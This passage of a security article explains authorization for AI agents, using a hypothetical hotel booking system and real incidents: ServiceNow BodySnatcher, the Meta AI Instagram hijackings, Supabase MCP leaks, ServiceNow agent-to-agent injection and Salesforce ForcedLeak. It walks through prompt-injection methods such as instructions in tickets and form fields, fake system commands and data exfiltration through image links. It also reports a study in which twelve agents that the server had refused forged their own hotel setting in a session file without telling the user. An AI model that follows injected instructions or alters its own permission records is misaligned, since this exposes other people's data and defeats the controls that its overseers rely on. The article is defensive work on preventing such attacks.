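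ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, which appeared on 12 January 2026. Two days later, CISA recorded that it knew of no exploitation, that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total (reproduced in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420*, 2026). AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then, but it also sells a product against attacks on ServiceNow's agents. Attackers needed even less for JeecgBoot's public chat, which required neither a secret nor an email address. The high score still seems right for a flaw that let a stranger take over a company's system.

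ServiceNow classified the flaw as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the example agent well but not the account linking. A company that relied on this label might remove tools from its agents but still let its own connections link people to accounts by email address. AppOmni warns that customers may have built such connections themselves, which ServiceNow's update would not fix.

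Its main recommendation is to require a second factor when ServiceNow links an outside account to an employee, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation step. An administrator must both change the setting and make sure the script that links the accounts contains the code that asks for the second factor and checks the answer. Without that code, the setting looks correct on the screen but adds no protection.

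### Instagram: a code sent to the attacker's mailbox

BodySnatcher had no known victims, but a similar mistake at Meta had about 20,000. In March 2026, Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be available to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and could reset passwords (404 Media, *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*). By the end of May, instructions for using it to take over accounts were circulating on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account during a password reset. Attackers gave their own addresses and received the link for choosing a new password.

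According to OffSeq's *Over 20,000 Instagram accounts stolen in Meta AI support hack*, the attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered them on 31 May. Meta put the number of accounts at 20,225. Android Authority summarises a later New York Times report that gives about 34,000 affected users, with roughly 20,000 accounts compromised. The attackers posted pro-Iranian images on one of them, the Obama White House account.

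The assistant did send a verification code to the new address and ask for it back, according to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*. But returning the code only proves that someone can read mail sent to that address. This is evidence that the person owns the account if the address was on the account before the conversation began. Here the attacker had just supplied the address, so returning the code was no evidence that she owned the account.

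Location didn't stop the attackers either. All About Cookies reports that they used a VPN, which passes traffic through a computer elsewhere, to appear to be in the region of the account they wanted. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) notes that Meta had written in December that its systems recognised people's usual devices and familiar locations better than ever.

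The attackers seem to have exploited a faulty check in Instagram's account recovery system, though news reports described them as tricking the chatbot. ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026) says the system did not properly verify that the address receiving the link matched the registered one. Meta planned to repair the authentication check, according to TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit* (2026). A model that was harder to trick might have refused some of the attackers' requests, but only by guesswork. The reset tool could have prevented all of the hijackings by taking no address as an argument and always sending the link to the registered one.

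According to OffSeq, the accounts that the attackers took over had no second factor. Engadget corrected its article to say that the attackers also targeted accounts with a second factor, using password resets. If both reports are right, the second factor kept the attackers out of those accounts after the first check had failed. That is better evidence for second factors than AppOmni's argument about what would have happened at ServiceNow.

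### Logging in again before the administrator agent opens

The hotel can ask for a fresh login whenever someone wants the administrator agent. Its router and its dispatcher both call `current_role` already, so the change fits into that function:

```
current_role(session):
  role = role_in_staff_database(session.user)   # "guest" if not logged in
  if role == "manager"
     and minutes_since(session.last_full_login) > 15:
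    return "guest"
  return role
```

`last_full_login` is the time when the manager last entered her password and second factor on the hotel's own login page. Fifteen minutes after that, the server starts sending her messages to the guest agent, which can't issue refunds. The page should then show a login button so that she understands why refunds have stopped working.

This protects the hotel when a manager leaves her laptop open at the front desk, or when someone steals the ID of a session she opened that morning. It would also have stopped the outsider at ServiceNow, provided the login took place on ServiceNow's own page and ServiceNow did not rely on the outside chat program to confirm it.

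The main drawback is that managers must log in often. A manager who issues a refund every half hour would log in about sixteen times in an eight-hour day. Long jobs can also be interrupted, because the dispatcher rereads the role before each call. A batch of twenty refunds that starts in the fourteenth minute after login may stop halfway. The hotel could instead check the age of the login only when a message arrives, and still check before each call that she is a manager. The batch would then finish, and she would still lose access at once if the hotel dismissed her.

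Making all sessions short is a cruder version of the same idea. It limits how long an attacker can use a stolen session, but it also makes a manager log in again to look up a free room. A time limit on the administrator agent alone gives most of the benefit. Short sessions also don't help when an attacker can create a new manager session at will, as in BodySnatcher, where the attacker could claim an administrator's identity whenever she wrote.

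The hotel needs the second factor because a fresh login that asks only for a password won't stop someone who has stolen it. AppOmni prefers an authenticator app to codes sent by text message, because attackers can deceive people by text or get a phone company to move a number to another SIM card. But a fake login page can still capture a code from an app and pass it on within seconds, and a manager who types codes sixteen times a day may stop checking the page's address.

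Employees also lose their phones, and then the hotel needs a way to let them back in. That recovery procedure is another way to log in, and Instagram's attackers targeted account recovery. In a small hotel, the safest procedure is probably for a manager to go to a colleague who knows her and can reset her second factor. A chain with hundreds of hotels can't rely on this and has to design its recovery procedure as carefully as its login.

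Some users, such as the script that runs at night, can't log in because they can't enter a code. Exempting the script from that rule would give it a manager's access without ever verifying its identity. It should have its own role, with only the one or two tools it needs.

### Managers on WhatsApp

The simplest rule is that everyone who writes to the hotel's WhatsApp number gets the guest agent. Managers then have to open the website to issue a refund, which is inconvenient when they are walking around the building with a phone.

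If the hotel wants to offer more, it can have the manager log in on the website first. The site shows her a random, single-use code, which she sends from WhatsApp. Before any model receives the message, an ordinary program checks the code against the one the site issued and connects her number to the administrator agent for fifteen minutes. She could only get the code by logging in, so sending it links her number to her account. At Instagram, the code went to an address the attacker had chosen, so receiving it didn't show any connection to the account.

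OpenClaw adds phones in a similar way. To connect the phone app from the control panel, the owner creates a setup code there, which OpenClaw says requires a session with administrator access. He can give the phone full or limited access. OpenClaw's instructions recommend full access, which includes administrative control of the gateway. An owner who mostly wants to chat from his phone might prefer limited access, since he is more likely to lose the phone than his home computer.

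### Testing the login, and limiting what an impostor can do

To test condition 3, the hotel should have someone try to get a manager's access without a manager's password. The tester can send a manager's email address in a request, add an identity header, send a message from an unknown phone, and use the password recovery page with an address that isn't on the account. She should run these tests from outside the hotel, through the same proxy the public uses. On a Clawdbot server, a test from the machine itself would have shown only the gateway trusting a local user, as its developers intended.

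An impostor may still get through, so the administrator agent's abilities matter too. OpenClaw recommends deciding first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and designing the rest on the assumption that someone can manipulate the model. AppOmni advises ServiceNow's customers to review agents before anyone can use them and to switch off idle ones. ServiceNow's tools flag agents unused for 90 days.

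The hotel could start by removing `create_user` and `grant_role` from the chat. It probably hires only a few people a month, and a manager can add them on the ordinary staff page in a minute or two. An impostor who reached the administrator agent could still issue refunds and change room rates until somebody noticed, but she could no longer use the chat to create an account that would let her back in after the hotel closed her session.

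## A hotel system and three frameworks: permitted tools, wrong arguments

The guest agent can expose other people's bookings even if the hotel has separated its agents perfectly. Suppose `show_my_booking` takes a booking number and returns the matching booking. A guest with booking 5512 asks for 5513 and reads a stranger's name, dates and address. The router correctly gave her the guest agent, the dispatcher found the tool on the guest list, and her session contains no administrator tool. Only condition 4 prevents this, by requiring permitted tools to check their arguments against the user's rights.

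Some online shops have had this problem. The security company Tenable (2026) reports that a shop chatbot from Yuma AI gave order details, including the items and the shipping address, to anyone who supplied a customer's email address or an order number. The visitor did not have to log in. Tenable's advisory lists no known solution.

Security researchers call the flaw broken object-level authorization. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), which classifies 84 cases from published bug reports, notes that OWASP has ranked it first since 2019 among the risks to APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other. In *AuthProbe*, Barach (2026) says the flaw persists partly because a malicious request looks exactly like a legitimate one, so firewalls do not catch it. A filter on the hotel's chat would have the same problem, because the owner of booking 5513 would also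 ask to see it.

### Checking who owns the booking

The hotel's dispatcher already passes the user from the session to every tool, so the fix is short:

```
show_my_booking(booking_number, user):
  booking = find_booking(booking_number)
  if user is missing or booking is missing
     or booking.guest != user:
    return "No such booking on your account."
  return booking
```

The tool gives the same answer for a stranger's booking as for a number that doesn't exist, so a guest can't use it to find out which numbers are real. The hotel could also drop the booking number argument, so that the model can't get it wrong, and have the tool return all of the user's bookings. Most guests have only one or two.

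Neither version helps a visitor who has not logged in, because her session contains no user. Other people can guess her booking number if the hotel numbers its bookings in order, and many may know her email address, so these are weak proof of identity. The hotel can ask her to log in, or send a code to the email address already on the booking. Ordinary software then checks the code and records in her session that she may see that one booking.

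The script that calls every tool as every role would miss this flaw, because guests may call `show_my_booking` and the script would count a successful call as correct. To find the flaw, the tester needs two guest accounts. Barach's AuthProbe automates this kind of test for ordinary web interfaces. It finds the records that each test account owns, requests one account's records while logged in as the other, and compares the response with what the owner receives. AuthProbe tests only reading, so the hotel should separately try to cancel one guest's booking from the other's account.

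### The stochastic deputy

An ownership check works well for a guest with one booking. It is weaker for a manager who runs three hotels, because she has a right to the records of all three. If her agent is supposed to be working on the first hotel but requests the second hotel's bookings, the check allows the request.

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a commercial system that holds many hotels' data in the same database tables. Each hotel is a tenant, meaning one of several customer organisations that share a system. Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, the Saudi company that operates the hotel system.

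Software of this kind usually takes the tenant as an argument. A request specifies hotel 2, the server confirms that the user is entitled to access it, and the database returns that hotel's rows. Baig and colleagues point out that this relies on an assumption developers rarely state, which is that their code determines the hotel in the request. This holds in an ordinary program, where an attacker has to change the code or steal a login to alter the hotel. In an agent, the model writes the hotel number after reading text that may include guests' notes, emails and documents from suppliers.

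They call such an agent a stochastic deputy, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy, and define it by three properties:

- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and selects which to use.
- Nothing guarantees that its selection is correct, and the same input may produce different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so anyone who can add text to what it reads can compete with the user's instructions.

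Because of the third property, nobody can rely on the agent to work out whose authority it should use. Testing can't guarantee that it will choose correctly, just as it can't guarantee that a model will obey a written rule.

The server's check therefore limits a user's agent to the rows of all the hotels she may see, whichever one she is working on. If she is a regional director with forty hotels, a successful injection can reach the data of all forty, but if she manages only one, it gains the attacker no other hotel's data.

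### What happened in 373 trials

Baig and colleagues gave agents a hotel task and compared three versions of a server's tools for reading reservations. The user was entitled to three hotels and was working on one. In the first version, the model supplied a hotel number and the server checked it against the user's entitlement. In the second, the tools had no hotel argument, and the server took the hotel from the session. The third was the same as the first, with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

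In some trials, the user asked for another hotel's figures under the plausible pretext of comparing properties. Others used a message made to look like a system command, or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. A few were harmless controls. The researchers judged each trial from the server's log rather than the agent's account.

The table shows how often the agent obtained another hotel's data in the trials with the plausible pretext.

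| Model | Hotel number as argument | No hotel argument | Argument plus written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Three versions of GPT-5.6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

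When the hotel number was an argument, agents requested another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials (63%), and the server supplied it every time. The request rate is the more informative result, because the server's code allowed all these requests, since the user was entitled to all three hotels. Several of the agents raised doubts about authorization and then fetched the data anyway.

It is debatable whether these 26 cases were breaches. The user who made the request had a right to see the second hotel's figures, and a real manager might well want the comparison. Baig and colleagues count them as leaks because the session was meant for one hotel. They chose an ordinary business request to show that neither the model nor a filter can tell from the wording whether the person has authority to make it.

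The other two kinds of request were clearly attacks. When the hotel number was an argument, they succeeded in 46 of 132 trials. None succeeded against Claude or the GPT-5.6 models. Against GPT-5.4 mini, the fake system command succeeded in all 18 trials and the hidden note in none. Against Gemini, the command succeeded in all 18 and the note in 9 of 18. A hotel that tested only one kind of attack could badly misjudge its model.

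Baig and colleagues also report that these attacks never succeeded in 108 trials of the second and third versions. All 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same attacks in the first version too. Baig and colleagues did not try the fake command or the hidden note on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini in the second or third version, so the trials provide very little evidence for their conclusion that the interface without a hotel argument withstands these attacks.

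The evidence for the written rule has a similar gap, because the models that most needed the rule never received it. Claude leaked in all 18 trials without the rule and in none of 18 with it, while GPT-5.6 had no leaks to prevent. Even for Claude, 18 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 18%, by the method the researchers used for their own intervals.

### Twelve agents that changed their own hotel

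When the tools had no hotel argument, the server never accepted a call for another hotel. The 12 leaks in the middle column of the table were possible because the test program stored the working hotel in a plain text file, and those agents had a shell, which let them run commands and edit files on the same machine. After the server refused them, they changed the hotel in the file or wrote a new file, then called the tool again. None of the 12 mentioned this to the user.

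The researchers' first detector checked for session files in unexpected places and found only five of these cases. In the other seven, the agent had edited its original file without moving it. A few agents also used a neighbouring trial's session file, so the log recorded their calls under that trial's name. A hotel's logs could mislead in the same way, because they name a session's owner even when somebody else is using it.

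The shell made forgery possible, but not every model did it. In a controlled comparison, Claude never forged its hotel, either in 15 trials with a shell and without a hotel argument or in another 15 with no shell. It is still safer to keep the agent away from any file or setting that records its permissions.

Fandaqah's real system lists the user's hotels in a signed token, so the server would detect such a change. Baig and colleagues sent the server seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credentials, and it refused them all. They did not send a valid token in that test, so a server that refused everyone would have produced the same result. In a separate test that bypassed the login layer, they applied one real user's entitlement to every permitted table and received rows only from that user's hotels.

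### Moving the choice out of the model's reach

Baig and colleagues recommend removing the tenant from the tool's arguments. A tool for listing reservations takes a status, a date and a maximum number of results, but no hotel. The server derives the permitted hotels from the verified token and ignores any identity that arrives in a header. The token must be parsed carefully. An early version accepted digits from other scripts, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel.

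The filter on hotels should also be applied below the tools, so that a developer who writes a new tool can't forget it. Baig and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the stronger one, the application's database account can read only filtered views of the tables, and a query that bypasses them fails with an error. In the weaker one, every query must go through an application module that adds the filter. A developer who gives that module an unfiltered query gets an error, but code that opens its own database connection can read every hotel's data.

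The filter has to cover every table in a query. Fandaqah's hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. In the worst case the researchers found, 15.72% of the rows in one table pointed to another hotel's record. A query that filtered reservations but not guests would have returned names and phone numbers from other hotels' records. As a last step, the server masks phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth in every result, but it leaves guests' names visible because the front desk needs them.

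This design restricts an agent to the hotels on the user's token, but doesn't by itself restrict it to the hotel she is working on. In the experiment, the session held a single hotel, but the production filter admits every hotel on the token. When a tool needs a specific hotel, another tool offers the choice. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their security goal is only to keep an agent within everything the user is entitled to access. If a text steers a regional director's agent, the agent could therefore still reach her other hotels.

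A hotel chain can close this gap by having the manager choose the hotel with a button. Ordinary code records the choice in the session, and the filter allows only that hotel until she changes it. She can select all three to compare them, accepting wider exposure during the comparison.

### Slow queries and missing rows

The filter can make the database much slower. An index normally lets a database go straight to one hotel's rows, but the obvious ways to test a row against a list of permitted hotels prevent the database from using the index properly. On the largest indexed table, with three hotels on the list, one such query took 5.8 seconds. A rewritten version took 0.1 seconds and was 57 times faster. The rewrite helps only if the table has an index on the hotel, and about a fifth of the permitted tables had no such index.

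Fandaqah's production system uses the weaker form of enforcement because the stronger one needs changes to the main database that nobody has yet approved. The weaker form is also slower for users with many hotels. A typical query took about 1.1 seconds for a user with 10 hotels but 10 seconds for a user with 15, because the database switched to a different search method. With the stronger form, it took 1.5 seconds for a user with 20 hotels. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to a missing index rather than to the isolation, but they could not add the index to confirm this.

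Opening a new database connection for every request added another 638 milliseconds, partly because the measurements went through a VPN. The system opens new connections because a reused one might still carry the previous user's list of hotels. The researchers had assumed the delay was negligible until they measured it, and now think it is worth reconsidering whether to reuse connections and reset the list for each request.

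In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. Hiding them is safe, but an agent that adds up a month's transactions from such a table could give a manager far too low a total. A builder should look for rows with no hotel before turning the filter on.

### What three frameworks check by default

Fandaqah wrote its own tool server. Many builders instead start from a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and dispatcher, and may assume that it also checks permissions. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three frameworks to see whether anything checks the values in a tool call after the model writes it and before the tool runs. The three were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company.

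All three frameworks limit which tools the agent has, but none checks by default whether the user is allowed to use the argument values in a given call. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the arguments the model wrote. They may check that an account number is text and an amount is a number, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit also passes on the amount, customer and payment as the model wrote them.

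Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this on a mock payment system, using a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatcher ran the call. The test didn't use a model, which is reasonable because it examined how the framework handles a bad call, not how often models write one.

The Stripe toolkit does have one important control. Its documentation explains that the permissions on the hotel's access key determine which tools are available, and Stripe strongly recommends using a restricted key. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that an agent with a secret key can issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. A restricted key can keep refunds away from an agent that doesn't need them, but it doesn't prevent a manager's agent that can issue refunds from sending 4,000 euros for booking 5512 when only 40 are owed.

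Not all of this is a defect in the frameworks, because a general library can't know which guest owns which booking. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim to have found a vulnerability that would merit an entry in the public catalogue. Builders can add the missing checks. LangChain's documentation on tools describes how to filter tools by a user's permissions and how to give a tool information that the model can't see. An example in LangChain's *Runtime* fetches a user's email preferences with a user ID that the application supplies and the model can't set. The hotel could write `show_my_booking` the same way. But a builder who never reads that page gets a working agent without the check, and ordinary use won't reveal that it is missing.

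### One refund through five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and does not use a model itself. For example, a manager's agent might request a refund of 40 euros on booking 5512 when the hotel has set a limit of 200 euros per refund.

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for `refund` in the hotel's written policy, finds it, and continues. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
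2. **Authorization.** It compares the booking number with the bookings that this manager may refund. The number 5512 is on the list.
3. **Money ceiling.** It confirms that the amount is an ordinary, finite number between zero and 200.
4. **Idempotency.** It confirms that the hotel's code has attached a unique key to this refund. A payment system that recognises the key can avoid paying twice if the agent repeats the call.
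5. **Default deny.** It allows the refund because the call has passed every check. If any check had failed or caused an error, it would have refused.

The policy must come from the hotel's own records, never from the model. If the model could add a booking to the list in the second step, so could an attacker who steered the model. Mellafe Zuvic also requires the policy to stay fixed during a conversation. This is simple for a merchant's payout account but awkward for bookings, because a guest who made a booking in the chat could not see it until she started a new conversation. It seems better for the hotel to look up ownership in the bookings database at each call, provided no guest tool can change who owns a booking.

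The money ceiling would let the agent refund 200 euros for a 40-euro parking charge, much as two models in the Skilder experiment paid out exactly the $500 limit. A better refund tool would take the number of the charge and let code supply the amount, as Baig and colleagues did with the hotel number. That would leave one fewer value to check.

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 hand-prepared bad calls, which included account names with invisible characters, misspelled tool names, strange amounts and missing keys. Writing these calls exposed a bug in an earlier version, which checked whether the amount was above the limit. The special value NaN ("not a number") passed that check because it never counts as greater than any number.

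In a second test, the attacking model, GLM-5.2, had 40 tries and learned the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones, and ScopeGate refused all 29. In further trials, three models acting as payment agents each attempted an unauthorized payout in ten out of ten runs, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt.

These results show that the program does what its design says on the inputs tried. Mellafe Zuvic built both the check and the tests, and says the zeros don't prove that nobody can get past it. There is less evidence that ScopeGate avoids blocking honest users. It refused none of 10 legitimate calls by two of those models, but a sample of 10 would almost certainly miss a problem like the one in Microsoft's network, where the controls blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations. None of the tests moved real money, and none could show whether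 a hotel had written the right policy.

### How often models attempt a forbidden call

To estimate how often such a check would have to block a call, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models. The attack text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. These figures count attempts in a test environment where the harness blocked any real effect, so they do not measure successful breaches. A hotel with a working check on each call could see the same attempts without any loss.

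The averages cover a wide range of results. GPT-4o mini attempted the action in every trial and GLM-5.2 in 8.7% of trials, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Yet in the experiment by Baig and colleagues, a model that identified itself as Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a fake system command in all 18 trials. The set-ups differed, and the two models may not be exactly the same version, but a hotel that chose Gemini for its perfect score in the first test would not have expected its result in the second.

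The wording of an attack also made a large difference. In separate runs, GLM-4.7 attempted the forbidden action in 28% of trials when the attack text was a crude demand, and in all trials when the text presented the action as part of the task. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from zero to 57%. Testing with crude attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

### Shorten the tool list or check each call?

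Researchers disagree about which control should come first. Uppala calls filtering the tool list "a prerequisite for secure agentic deployment". The second check in Uppala's proxy doesn't cover the values in a call, so an agent allowed to use payment tools could refund any amount.

Mellafe Zuvic considers such filtering necessary but insufficient, and decides on each call individually. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that a system should authorize each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting the agent in advance. They say the decision should take into account whose authority the agent is using and where the text that prompted the action came from.

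The two sides disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. Uppala's concern is an agent that picks a tool outside its own set, while Mellafe Zuvic's is an agent that uses one of its own tools with values chosen by an attacker. The table compares the two controls, each used alone in the hotel. The first is a tool list for each role, which the dispatcher enforces without checking values. The second offers every tool to every user and checks the user's rights and the values on each call.

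| Attack | Tool list alone | Check on each call alone |
|---|---|---|
| A guest asks for a refund | Stopped | Stopped, if the refund check is correct |
| A guest exploits a bug in the refund check | Stopped | Not stopped |
| A guest gets the model to describe the refund tool | Stopped | Not stopped |
| A guest asks for a stranger's booking | Not stopped | Stopped |
| A manager's agent tries to refund 4,000 euros | Not stopped | Stopped by the ceiling |
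| A manager's agent makes fifty small refunds | Not stopped | Not stopped, unless code counts them |
| A guest's review leads a manager's agent to make one normal-looking refund | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The tool list guards against faulty checks on individual calls, such as ScopeGate's "not a number" bug. With separate agents, a guest could not have used that bug to get a refund, because the dispatcher would have rejected her call before any code checked the amount. If the check on each call were perfect, the list would be nearly redundant.

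The list also reduces the amount of code exposed to anonymous strangers. If guests can reach only three tools, the hotel can start with the checks inside those three, and `show_my_booking` is the most urgent because it reveals personal data. The checks on `refund` still matter, but they only have to stop bad requests that come from managers or from whatever the managers' agents read.

Neither control handles many small actions well. Surapani and colleagues list bounds on aggregation, or limits on what many permitted calls add up to, among the main unsolved problems. A hotel can at least cap the daily total for refunds and the number of bookings one session may open. The server must keep these counts across conversations, since otherwise they would reset to zero whenever an agent started a new one.

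## Supabase, ServiceNow and Salesforce: guest text read by a privileged agent

A guest without access to the refund tool can still write text that a manager's agent reads. If that text steers the agent into requesting a refund, the router, the dispatcher and the per-call check all allow the request, because the manager is entitled to make it. Only condition 5, which requires that guests' text cannot steer the administrator agent, covers this case. In 2025, researchers showed that products from Supabase, ServiceNow and Salesforce did not meet this condition.

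### A support ticket read by a developer's agent

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets a programming agent query them. In mid-2025, a team at General Analysis showed how an outsider could extract private data through this connection. Willison (2025) quotes the central part of their account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

The customer in the demonstration could write support tickets and see the text of her own. Row-level security, database rules that limit which rows each account may see, kept her from other people's data. The developer who ran the app was entitled to see all of it. His agent, in the code editor Cursor, connected to the database through `service_role`, an account that is exempt from row-level security.

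The customer put instructions for an agent into her ticket. They had no effect until the developer asked his agent to list the latest tickets. The agent read hers, followed the instructions, queried the private data and wrote it into the text field she could see. She needed no special rights, and the developer's request was routine.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from possible attackers and can send data out. Here a single MCP server provided all three. Removing any one of them would have stopped the leak.

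Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak. Supabase denies that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, which it says remains fully enforced, but concedes that the server had higher privileges in this demonstration. Its claim is consistent with the demonstration because row-level security still applied to the customer's account, while the agent read her ticket under an account that was exempt from it. Supabase also said that nobody had reported a customer leak through MCP.

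Supabase had already tried to protect the model. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, tested this on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now mainly recommends keeping agents away from production data (the live records of real customers) and giving them a development copy or anonymised data instead.

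This works for a developer who is writing code, but a hotel manager needs her agent to read real complaints. Supabase's read-only mode is closer to what she needs. In this mode, the server runs queries as a database user who cannot write, according to a copy of Supabase's instructions. That would have kept the agent from writing the data into the ticket, but not from reading it and sending it out through another tool. Supabase still considers prompt injection the biggest concern in this mode.

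### An agent that calls another agent

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and share work. Aaron Costello of AppOmni used this feature to attack a real administrator through a support ticket. He also found BodySnatcher, which instead let an outsider pose as an administrator.

ServiceNow's agent discovery feature has three requirements, and the defaults met all of them. The language model has to support it, and both available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically puts agents in one team when a company publishes them to the same chat. Each agent also has to be marked as discoverable, which happens when it is published. If an agent then can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team for one that can. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know this component exists.

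Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat that only the administrator could use. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then logged in as a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and wrote a ticket directing any agent that read it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into his own, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator asked the first agent about the new ticket, it called the second to do the copying. The ordinary user could then open his own ticket and read the confidential text. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

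By default, the agents run with the rights of the person who started the conversation, no matter who wrote the text they read. In Costello's test, both agents had the administrator's rights and differed only in their tools, although TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. ServiceNow's access rules had kept the ordinary user out of the confidential ticket but allowed every step the agents took. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make an ordinary user an administrator and to email data out.

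ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", as The Hacker News (2025) reported. ServiceNow has a point, because customers want agents that cooperate and an administrator's agent should be able to edit tickets. The defaults are harder to defend, because a company that publishes a ticket summariser and a record editor to the same chat has connected them, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

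AppOmni recommends dividing the agents into teams, each containing only the agents needed for one task. Customers can do this without buying AppOmni's monitoring product.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated the same weakness in AIOS-AutoGen, a system whose agents broadcast messages to each other. A search agent from an untrusted source contained a hidden instruction to ask the smart lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent opened it, although the search agent's tool list did not include the lock. A hostile web page could lead a benign search agent to make the same request.

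If the hotel lets its agents delegate, the dispatcher can refuse any delegated call unless the tool is on both agents' lists. A ticket reader without `refund` could still ask another agent for a refund, but the dispatcher would refuse the resulting call. Code has to record which agent made the request, because the second agent can judge that only from the message text.

### ForcedLeak: data leaving in the reply

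Salesforce sells software for managing customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website, where people such as conference attendees can leave their details. Each submission becomes a lead, a record of a possible customer, and employees can ask Salesforce's Agentforce agent about it. Noma Security found that someone who filled in the form could steal data from other leads when an employee asked the agent about the submission. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Its severity score was 9.4 out of 10.

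The attacker put instructions in the form's description field. An employee later asked the agent about the lead, and the agent collected the email addresses of other leads. Willison (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak* that the data then left through an image. The agent's reply contained a link to an image on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the link's address. When a browser tries to display the image, it sends the whole address to that server.

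The attack only required an agent that could read leads and answer a question. The attacker didn't need an account, and the agent didn't need to be able to send email or edit records. The hotel's dispatcher checks tool calls but not replies, because a reply is meant to be text for the user. If the manager's page loads images from anywhere, an image in the reply can send data out of the hotel without a tool call. The page should show the model's replies as plain text, or load images only from the hotel's own server.

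Salesforce had a defence of this kind, a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load things from. The attack got around it using an expired domain. Salesforce has since secured the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

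This blocks the route ForcedLeak used to send data out. A submission can still steer the agent, so a company that also lets the agent send email or update records still has to control those tools. Salesforce Ben also lists input validation and injection detection among the recommended measures. These may catch crude attacks, but part of the ForcedLeak text was ordinary questions about leads that an employee might well have asked.

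SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the theft as something attackers could have done, without saying that any did. It also notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform.

### Why separation can raise the stakes

Guests already had a route to the manager's tools before the hotel split its agent in two, because the single agent had `refund` available when it read their complaints for a manager. After the split, every dangerous tool is in the agent that reads those complaints, so a guest who finds nothing useful in her own chat has a good reason to write something for a manager to open.

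The hotel may also add tools to the administrator agent because guests can't open it, such as letting managers export the guest list or pay suppliers from the chat. Each new tool increases the damage one complaint could do. Costello's test is a warning, since the chat he attacked was open only to the administrator.

Separating people by role leaves one part of the problem unsolved, because a manager's job includes both reading what guests write and spending the hotel's money. To keep guest text from influencing spending, the hotel has to divide the manager's work between agents or steps.

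### Separate memories

The hotel already stores each conversation by session and agent, so a guest's chat never enters the manager's context. Ji and colleagues conclude that a system must keep different users' contexts apart. They tested SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected commands, by combining a homeowner's harmless request with a guest's demand to open the front door, and found that the attack was still highly feasible.

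Separate chat memories would not have prevented any of the three product attacks, though, because the text arrived through a ticket or a form, which the company keeps so that employees can read what outsiders write. At the hotel, booking remarks and the cancellation queue serve as a memory shared by guests and managers, and the hotel can't separate it without giving up the feature.

The server can limit how long guest text stays in the manager's context. If a manager asks for a summary of reviews at nine and a refund at three in the same conversation, the reviews are still in context when the model writes the refund call. An attacker can exploit this with text that tells the agent to wait for the next request.

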